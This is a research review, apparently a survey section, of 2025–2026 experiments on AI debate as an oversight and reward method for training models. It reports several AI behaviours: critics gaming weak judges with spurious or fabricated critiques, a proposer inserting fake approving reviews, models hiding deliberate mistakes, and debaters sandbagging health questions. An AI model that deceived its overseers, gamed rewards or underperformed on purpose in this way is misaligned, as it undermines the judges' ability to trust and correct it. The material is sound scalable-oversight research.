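The gap between an equilibrium and what training finds is still a concern. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reports that slight noise in a verifier's feedback can reduce the accuracy of learning disproportionately, and that having debaters compete can be worse for learning than having them cooperate. Guan and Hou's rewards were only weakly related to correctness, so their failure is consistent with the finding about noise. For the next attempt, they recommend starting with final claims that a program can check exactly, and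 training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable before training the prover.

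## Testing debate as a reward before training on it, 2025 and 2026

When a debate training run fails, as Guan and Hou's did, it is hard to tell whether the rules, the judge, the models or the training settings were at fault. Researchers can test some of these separately, and with much less compute, without training the debaters. They can have a judge label a fixed set of answers and compare its labels with an answer key. They can also use best-of-N sampling to estimate which answers a debate reward would favor. Arcadia Alignment considers good results on such tests necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

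### A supervisor that reads debates

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) was an early test of using debates to train a weak supervisor. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for and against an answer over three turns. The smaller Qwen-7B was trained on the transcripts, using known correct answers, to predict whether the answer was right. It then labelled new questions, and another copy of Qwen-14B was trained on those labels.

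On science questions, the larger model reached 92.6% accuracy when its supervisor read debates, 91.5% when the supervisor had no debates to read, and 93.4% when the model trained on the correct answers. The gains from debate on three other datasets were 0.6 or 0.7 points. One of these datasets provides little evidence, because even the model trained on the correct answers scored only 50.8% on a two-way choice.

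Most of the gain on the science questions came from averaging. A single supervisor that read one debate per question raised the larger model's accuracy only to 91.7%. The 92.6% came from averaging the labels of four supervisors that each read a different debate. Four supervisors that read the same debates gave 91.8%.

This was one of the first experiments in which debates affected a model's own answers, but the debates did not serve as a reward. The supervisor produced all its labels before the larger model began training, so that model could not learn which wrong answers the supervisor would accept.

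### When a critic improves the labels

Elasky and colleagues tested the labels themselves in May 2026. A strong model wrote a solution, a copy of that model critiqued it and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to quote.

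In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added competition mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a score for identifying right solutions and a score for identifying wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
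|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
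| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and logic, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs (p < 0.01 for each) and made no significant difference for the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, consultancy improved on code and debate's lead there fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

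On mathematics, debate also beat consultancy for two of the three pairs, but consultancy is a misleading baseline there because it made every judge worse than reading the solution alone. The solver's defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge did only as well with debate as it did when reading the solution alone. Of these set-ups, a judge that reads only the solution is the closest to ordinary RLAIF, and debate clearly beat that judge for only four of the eight pairs.

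One commenter, who had worked on earlier debate studies, objected that macro-F1 rewards balanced verdicts even if the judge is guessing. On an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, a judge that accepts half at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect explained only about one of the 14 points on code. They also checked the results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Debate still beat consultancy for all five pairs.

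Youden's J is probably the most useful of these measures for training, because it equals the average extra reward a right answer gets over a wrong one when the reward is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The published figures imply that debate raised J by 26 to 29 percentage points for the three successful pairs on code and logic, and by 12 or 13 points for the two on mathematics. For the larger Qwen pair on code, nearly all of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions about 28 points more often, since it accepted right ones about as often as before.

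### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues argued that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. On code and logic, both conditions held for the three pairs that improved and neither held for the other two.

Every debater, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, was better at checking solutions than at writing them. The models solved 60–74% of problems and checked solutions with 76–91% accuracy. This advantage isn't enough on its own. The gpt-oss critic classified solutions slightly less accurately than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points more accurate than its judge, so these critics had almost nothing to add.

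The researchers reviewed transcripts that had ended in a correct verdict to see whether judges checked the critic's claims. Judges in the successful pairs did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 67–82% of consultancy cases, but in only 16–31% of cases once a critic had spoken, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

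The evidence that checking caused the improvement is weaker than the evidence about the critic's skill. The two conditions always appeared together, so we can't tell from five pairs whether both are needed. Judges in the successful pairs also ended up within three points of their critic's own macro-F1, as we would expect if they had simply copied the critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge judged 87.5% of cases correctly when its critic was right and 46.6% when its critic was wrong. In their June post, Elasky and colleagues conceded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", although they had instructed it to verify the solution for itself.

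A judge that copies a good critic still produces good labels, but copying is a poor basis for training. These critics were not competing for a reward and could agree with a correct solution. If developers rewarded a critic for getting solutions rejected, and the judge kept following its advice, the reward would do little to keep the critic accurate. The same commenter objected that letting the critic agree makes the set-up a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The researchers accepted this description and proposed rewarding the two models against each other when they disagree and penalising both when they agree on a wrong answer, though this would still require a way to detect that the answer was wrong.

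The later speeches made no measurable difference for the successful pairs on code and logic, so a single critique was enough for labelling and took less compute. Elasky and colleagues did not extend this finding to training, where rebuttals might affect what the models learn even if they rarely change a verdict.

### Selecting solutions and critiques together

Better labels on a fixed set of solutions don't show which solutions a model would move towards if it trained on those labels. In July 2026, Arcadia Alignment used nested best-of-N to estimate this for both players at once. The best-of-N studies of 2024 had selected arguments for assigned answers. Here the proposer wrote its own solutions, and the main measure was answer accuracy. The procedure, without rebuttals, works as follows:

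1. The debater model writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the critic's selection favors the critiques that lead to the lowest probabilities. The average probability under that selection becomes the solution's value.
4. The proposer's selection favors the solutions with the highest values.
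5. The answer key shows how likely the selected solution is to be right.

The researchers can vary the strength of either player's selection without generating anything new. Suppose a pool holds N items ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), and best-of-n draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The chance of keeping the item ranked r is:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that every draw has rank r or lower, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, so their difference is the chance that the best draw has rank exactly r. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version of this formula, which covers any finite set of outputs with distinct scores. In a pool of 50, the top item has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10.

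Optimising the critic can change which answer the proposer's selection favours. In a small example, answer A scores 0.95 under one critique and 0.45 under another, while answer B scores 0.65 and 0.60. With an unoptimised critic, each answer's value is its average, 0.70 for A and 0.625 for B, so the selection favours A. A critic that always finds the most damaging critique lowers the values to 0.45 and 0.60, so the selection favours B. Even best-of-2 reverses the order, because it picks the more damaging critique three times in four, giving A a value of 0.575 and B about 0.61.

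The reversal helps if A scored 0.45 because the critique found a real error, since the stronger critic has then steered the proposer away from a wrong answer. It does harm if the objection was convincing but false, because a correct answer has then lost the reward.

### Why selection can stand in for training

The case for this shortcut rests largely on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for human preferences. They optimised a language model against the small models, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the scores from the larger model rose at first and later fell, as the language model began to exploit the small models' errors.

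Best-of-N and reinforcement learning also gave a broadly similar relationship between the score being optimised and the score that mattered, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Arcadia Alignment therefore expects the direction of its best-of-N curves to carry over to training better than the final accuracies do, because training can move much further along the curve. But Gao and colleagues studied one model optimised against a fixed grader, so their result is weaker evidence about a game in which the opponent also changes.

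The method is cheaper than a training run but still expensive. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question takes about 52,500 model calls, which cost about $500 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, plus $3 for judging. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions, most of which Sonnet usually got wrong. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

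### What critics and rebuttals changed

Without a critic, selecting code solutions by the judge's score led to judge hacking, in which the judge approved more of the selected solutions but fewer were correct. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge's score isn't always a bad target for optimization.

Adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on code and Lean, where the judge's approval fell and accuracy rose. A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further on code and ARC but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer also won more often. The rebuttals may have persuaded the judge to accept broken proofs, which it had to judge by reading because it could not run Lean. The broad pattern also held with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions randomly chosen from those Sonnet got right only some of the time.

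The extra speeches also gave the debaters more text to work through the problem. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on code and ARC. On Lean, extra thinking helped more than debate, so for that task developers would do better to let the proposer think longer.

The benefit of rebuttals on code and ARC seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches added nothing, but differences in set-up could explain this. Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution, so a proposer with a right answer had false objections to correct, whereas the critic in the earlier study could agree with the proposer. Arcadia also used rebuttals to choose among many solutions to the same question, while the earlier study measured verdicts on one solution at a time.

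### Why a stronger critic made no detectable difference

Selecting the best of 10 critiques did not detectably improve the proposer's accuracy over an unoptimised critic on any of the three tasks. Optimising the rebuttals made no clear difference either. The 2018 proposal relied on self-play to drive improvement, but here a model only told to criticise provided essentially all of the benefit.

The unoptimised critic was a strong baseline because each solution's value was the judge's average score over a large pool of critiques. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging over extra critiques had a large effect, while picking the most damaging one had a minimal effect, except on code with rebuttals. Lang and colleagues' supervisors had also gained mainly from averaging over several debates. This suggests that, for training, several ordinary critiques of each solution might be a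 better use of computing power than one highly optimised critique.

Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training the critic is useful, and there are good reasons for this caution. When the proposer's selection is weak, even a perfect critic can help only a little. If 30% of solutions are correct, best-of-2 with a perfect judge finds a correct one only 51% of the time. When the critic's selection is strong, the estimate depends on a few extreme critiques, which makes a small benefit hard to separate from noise. Accuracy on code and ARC was also close to its maximum once the proposer had been optimised against a critic and rebuttal.

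Optimizing the proposer harder could change the result. A proposer that has learned to defeat an ordinary critic may need a stronger opponent, and some of Arcadia's curves had begun to bend downwards, possibly an early sign of this. Training can also teach a proposer to reuse a trick that worked on an earlier question, which best-of-N can't do. Finally, the debaters had to write without reasoning first. Critics often listed several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to believe them.

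Optimising the critic seemed to help on five of the ten programming problems, because stronger critics more often found an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critic could not find such an input, and optimisation made matters worse.

One of the published successes also shows how little the judge may check. The problem was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The proposed program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. According to the winning critique, the correct value was 4, and the judge's probability that the program was right fell to zero.

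The correct value is 5. The first move reaches the end of one arm. Each pair of moves after that leads back to the centre and out again, with an even chance of reaching the other end, so it takes two pairs on average, or four more moves. The critique was right that the formula fails, but its calculation was wrong and the judge accepted it anyway. If false calculations also work against correct programs, a critic trained to win will learn to use them. In their reinforcement learning runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics risk hacking the judge unless developers constrain the players.

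### Asking the models to agree instead

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to avoid this contest. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each tries to identify the crux (the premise or step on which they differ) and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

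The researchers tested this method, which they call disagreement resolution, on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right. Averaged over two pairs of models, two judges and three datasets, the results were as follows:

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

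Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its lead depended heavily on the models. The lead averaged 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a further test with the second pair, debate did slightly better when the judge was stronger.

The judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in every dataset, and in the reported check, GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The figure therefore mostly measures how often two models reach agreement on the right answer. Always accepting the first answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%, though a judge might not know in advance which model was more accurate.

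Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and they did not test the method in training. Using it as a training reward would encourage the collusion that Irving and colleagues warned of in 2018. If the judge accepts nearly every answer the two models agree on, they can earn the reward just by agreeing.

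## Reinforcement learning on whole debates, 2026

In the summer of 2026, two teams ran the experiment that the 2018 proposal had called for, using judges' verdicts on whole debates to train models that chose their own answers. Both teams used mathematics problems and did not use the answer key in the debate reward. The models' answers improved in both cases, but the first team's judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. The second team's judge stayed much more reliable, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

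### Better answers and harsher critics

A team of four published the earlier results in July 2026. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the main judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. In short debates, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided. In longer debates, the proposer replied and the critic spoke again before the judge decided. Each piece of writing, including each debater's private reasoning, could be up to 768 tokens long, or several hundred words.

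For comparison, the team also trained the model without a critic, once on the judge's verdicts and once on the answer key. They called the run on the judge's verdicts consultancy, but the model chose its own answer, so it amounts to RLAIF. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions and cost about $2.50, or about $250 for 100 steps.

Answer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate finished between RLAIF and RLVR, as the team had predicted. With a copy of Qwen as the judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because this judge separated right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

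Meanwhile, in the longer debates with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdicts and the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whatever it contained, for example by calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof, which the team called "spurious critiques". In the longer debates, the critic also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly and mildly with the Qwen judge.

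The team blamed the game's rules, under which the critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected a solution, gained nothing by being honest, and always spoke last. Possible remedies include a large penalty when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The team did not know whether such changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to subtler tricks.

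### How answers can improve while verdicts get worse

A judge that rejects most correct solutions can still teach a model to write correct ones, because policy-gradient training depends on differences in reward and not on its level. Suppose that 80% of the proposer's solutions are right, and that the critic's harsh language lowers the acceptance of right and wrong solutions by the same amount:

| | Before | After |
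|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a right solution | 80% | 35% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution | 50% | 5% |
| Extra reward for a right solution | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 74% | 47% |

The judge's verdicts are now less accurate than chance, but a right solution still earns 0.30 more than a wrong one. This can't continue indefinitely, because if the critic got every solution rejected, right and wrong solutions would earn the same and the proposer would learn nothing.

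These figures are invented, and the real improvement may also have another cause. The 768-token limit made the problems harder for Qwen, so some of the gain may have come from learning to reason within that limit. Any of the rewards could have encouraged this, which would help explain why accuracy rose in every run, but not why debate did better than RLAIF.

The published curves come from a single random seed, so the ranking of the methods could partly reflect chance. The team had also spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They described the results as "signs-of-life". The runs are therefore weak evidence that debate beats RLAIF. The evidence for spurious critiques is stronger, because the team saw them in the transcripts and found the same pattern with both judges.

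### A stronger model and harder problems

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a larger set of runs from Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights, as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

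The researchers compared RLAIF and RLVR with two forms of debate. In the standard form, the judge read the solution and one critique. In the longer form, the judge also read the proposer's rebuttal.

The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. It gave eight independent verdicts on each debate, and the debaters split the reward in proportion to the verdicts in their favor. Averaging the verdicts makes the reward less noisy. A solution that the judge accepts five times in eight reliably earns more than one it accepts once in eight, whereas a single verdict on each could reverse their order.

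The debaters could reason privately before writing. Solutions had no word limit, but critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the penalty for exceeding it grew with the excess.

One model played both proposer and critic. For each question, the researchers picked one turn at random to train on, played the debate once up to that point, and sampled several versions of the chosen turn. They continued each version to a verdict. When the chosen turn was the critique, for example, this showed which of several critiques of the same solution did best. Because the turn was chosen at random, about half of each batch trained the proposer and half the critic. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, so debate took longer than RLAIF to reach its best accuracy.

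### Measuring how well the judge tells right from wrong

A judge can be fairly accurate simply because most of the answers it sees are right. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four combinations of verdict and truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 means every verdict is wrong.

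Suppose a judge reads 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and accepts 60 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 70%, because 60 + 10 of its 100 verdicts are correct. Its MCC is much less impressive:

(60 × 10 − 20 × 10) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20) = 400 / 1,833 ≈ 0.22

A judge that accepted all 100 answers would also be 70% accurate. The MCC is low because this judge accepts two-thirds of the wrong answers, so the average reward for a right answer is only 0.19 higher than for a wrong one.

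The researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, whereas the Qwen team's results concerned the judge's accuracy, so the two are hard to compare directly. In the invented example above, accuracy falls from 74% to 47% while the MCC hardly moves, from 0.27 to 0.26. A critic that makes the judge equally harsh towards all solutions can therefore make many more verdicts wrong with little effect on the MCC. Accuracy is a better guide than the MCC to whether anyone should rely on an individual verdict, though the MCC is more useful for telling whether the proposer can learn from the judge.

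### Two points at the peak, and a larger difference later

Kenton and colleagues found the following peak accuracies on the test problems:

| Training method | Peak answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate peaked 2.11 points above RLAIF and RLVR peaked 4.67 points above RLAIF, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR.

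That fraction is uncertain because it relies on only one RLVR run, along with three RLAIF runs and four debate runs. If the RLVR peak had been one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than RLAIF's. They acknowledged that this estimate is too high because their calculation treated repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

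The two-point difference understates the practical benefit of debate, because it compares debate with an RLAIF baseline stopped at the ideal moment. After that peak, RLAIF's reward kept rising while answer accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, and the MCC remained stable for much longer. The researchers could find each method's peak only because they had an answer key. On a task without one, developers would not know when to stop, and training with RLAIF for too long would erase much of its gain.

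A win rate can stay steady while both debaters improve at the same speed, so the researchers checked for changes by matching proposers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. The researchers found no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018, in which the debaters repeatedly learn and forget how to expose a lie.

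Two simpler remedies without a critic did worse than ordinary RLAIF. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, but the model learned to hack these comparisons even faster. In the other, the model had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. These failures suggest that debate's advantage came from more than giving the judge something to compare or making solutions tidier.

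Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why the peak was higher with debate. They suspect that a more reliable judge lets the model learn mathematics for longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn reward. They also cannot explain why debate levelled off below RLVR.

### What the models learned to write

In the RLAIF runs, the proposer learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the real judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

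In one published example, a boss delivers nine letters in order, placing each on top of a pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The model answered 2⁷ = 128, on the grounds that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could remain. This assumes that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type some of the others before it arrives. The real judge accepted the model's answer. The solution also contained made-up favourable reviews by a critic and a judge, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, but this run had no critic.

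In the debate runs, solutions from late in training did not show the hacking seen in the baseline, although the proposer still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic developed two main strategies: pointing out steps the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and quibbling about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

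In a more encouraging example, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It proved that the value could not be below about 15.86 and gave that bound as the answer. The critic objected that no positive numbers reach the bound. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and rejected the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97. The critic found the decisive error and explained it within 100 words, which is how debate was meant to work in the 2018 proposal.

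The critic's instructions had little lasting effect. The standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same way under both prompts. Elasky and colleagues had let their critics agree with correct solutions, and those critics gave their judges useful advice. The DeepMind runs suggest that critics would stop agreeing with correct solutions if training rewarded them more whenever the judge rejected a solution.

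### Critics without a word limit

In preliminary experiments, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues reported in a blog post that answer accuracy collapsed as a result. They now think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

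The critic also has a more basic advantage, because it can read the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the proposer must write a solution that will withstand any attack. The blog post treats this partly as a strength, since it forces the proposer to be very convincing. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer, so a dishonest critic does no harm if it still helps improve that answer. The researchers compare the critic to a lawyer who argues the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty.

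That comparison works only if the best-supported arguments usually win. The actual critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Such language adds nothing to the training signal if it works equally well against right and wrong solutions, and it makes the signal worse if it works better against right ones, for instance because their explanations are less cautious.

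A word limit reduced judge hacking, and the researchers found similar accuracy with all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could sometimes dominate the debate, though answer accuracy remained stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error in a long solution. On a task without an answer key, it would be harder to tell whether a particular limit had prevented judge hacking or only kept the critic from making useful criticisms.

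### A weaker judge needs a rebuttal

The judge in the main runs reasoned at length and could solve many of the problems itself. Kenton and colleagues then weakened it by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, RLAIF led to faster hacking. Debate with one critique achieved higher judge MCC and answer accuracy than RLAIF, and adding a rebuttal raised both further. With a rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. In preliminary tests with the full-strength judge, a rebuttal had brought no benefit.

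The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer's rebuttals contained accusations and words in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics after a critique and rebuttal than after a critique alone. One plausible reason is that a proposer can easily show that an invented quotation isn't in its solution, even to a judge that can't check the whole argument.

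Rebuttals may matter most when the judge can't check a critique itself. That would fit Arcadia Alignment's mostly positive results from rebuttals with a judge that could not reason before answering.

With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC fell about as fast as the full-strength judge's did in ordinary debate, but from a lower starting point. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may therefore matter more than the level. This makes sense for training, because a model can still learn slowly from a judge that favours right answers only slightly, but will lose what it has learned if the judge gradually comes to favour convincing wrong answers.

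### Teaching a critic to persuade the judge of the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs. To find out whether it could have learned more, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, whether by attacking a wrong solution or defending a right one, and it improved only slowly.

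The model could evidently learn to recognise errors more easily than to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its first opinion. Yet long critiques had easily swayed the same judge, which is troubling for a method that relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

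The contrast isn't a clean test of that claim, because the truthful critic had to argue for some solutions and against others, whereas an ordinary critic always argues against them. The judging rule also made the truthful critic's task harder. Only the final answer counts, so a critic that finds a gap in the reasoning hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. If the judge had to assess the reasoning, a critic could win by pointing to a single bad step, as in the original theory.

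### Models instructed to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could overcome instructions to mislead. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide a subtle mistake in its written solution so that the final answer would be wrong. At first it obeyed, though sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, and peak accuracy was about as high as without the instruction. Both RLAIF and debate had this effect, though debate again gave a higher peak and a more reliable judge.

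The researchers' explanation is that it is easier to win by solving a problem correctly than by defending a false solution. With RLAIF and the weakened judge, the model abandoned the instruction after about 20% of the training steps and then began to hack the judge. When both debaters had misleading instructions, the proposer's accuracy still recovered, because its wrong solutions were losing reward. The critic, however, kept claiming nonexistent arithmetic errors, which earned reward because the judge kept accepting the claims.

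The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. In other circumstances, debate can be slower to remove a tendency to underperform. In another 2026 study, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in debates about multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They first fine-tuned the model to answer everything incorrectly. During the debates, they told both debaters to give wrong answers to health questions by always choosing option A, and to answer other questions normally. Health questions made up about 14% of the training set.

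Accuracy on the other subjects recovered towards that of the original model, but accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly, especially with longer debates. Brown and colleagues found evidence against the initial impression that the debaters were successfully colluding to hide what they knew. The debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others, and judges usually penalised attempts to answer wrongly. When half of the training questions were about health, accuracy on both groups of questions recovered at the same rate. Training only on the other subjects barely improved health answers, whereas without the instruction, improvement on those subjects carried over to health almost perfectly.

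The instruction had apparently stopped what the model learned on one subject from helping it on another, an effect Brown and colleagues call generalisation splitting. This may explain the difference from the DeepMind result, where every training question came with the misleading instruction, so training acted directly on the bad behaviour. A model that behaves badly only in situations that training rarely covers could keep doing so for much longer.

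A tendency fine-tuned into a model can also persist through further training. In a simpler experiment, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter critic to accept false claims about health, then trained it against judges that penalised this with varying reliability. Even when the judge penalised every such mistake, the critic's detection rate rose from about 8% to only about 74% over 6,380 steps, and was still rising. A critic without the tendency had levelled off near 90%. Less reliable judges slowed the recovery further. These results show that weak judges and uneven training data would make it easier for a model to deliberately avoid learning, but they don't show that a model would do so.

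### Why the two main runs came out differently

The July and August results agree on answer accuracy but seem to disagree on what happens to the judge. Their designs differed in several ways:

| | Qwen runs | DeepMind runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Hardest two levels of MATH | Similar to AIME |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
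| Answer accuracy with RLAIF | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Answer accuracy with debate | Rose further | Rose further, then held |
| Verdicts with debate | Rejected more correct solutions | Stayed much more reliable than with RLAIF |

Kenton and colleagues criticise the Qwen experiment for using problems that were too easy. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge solutions well, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the Qwen team had to handicap the model with a short limit on its reasoning. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained still had to learn how to solve the problems and how to criticise solutions.

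The criticism is fair and could explain part of the difference. A critic that already recognises nearly every error can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive, and if most solutions are right, it has to persuade the judge of something false. The Qwen runs also never reached the point where RLAIF damages answer accuracy, so they could not show whether debate prevents that.

But easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as the DeepMind critic could in the main runs, and its judge was probably less able to check what it wrote. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their own judge, their critic also began to rely on bluffs. Long critiques and a weak judge seem the most likely causes of the Qwen judge's decline. Nobody has repeated the Qwen runs with a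 100-word limit, which would be an inexpensive test.

Harder problems don't remove the critic's incentive to mislead the judge either. When the DeepMind model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, about three in four critiques attacked a right answer, and the critic could win those debates only by misleading the judge.

### Does the critic need to be trained too?

The two sets of runs also leave open whether training the critic is worthwhile. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with frozen critics did about as well as RLAIF or worse, and conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N study, however, a critic that was only told to find flaws improved the selected answers, and optimising it made no detectable difference.

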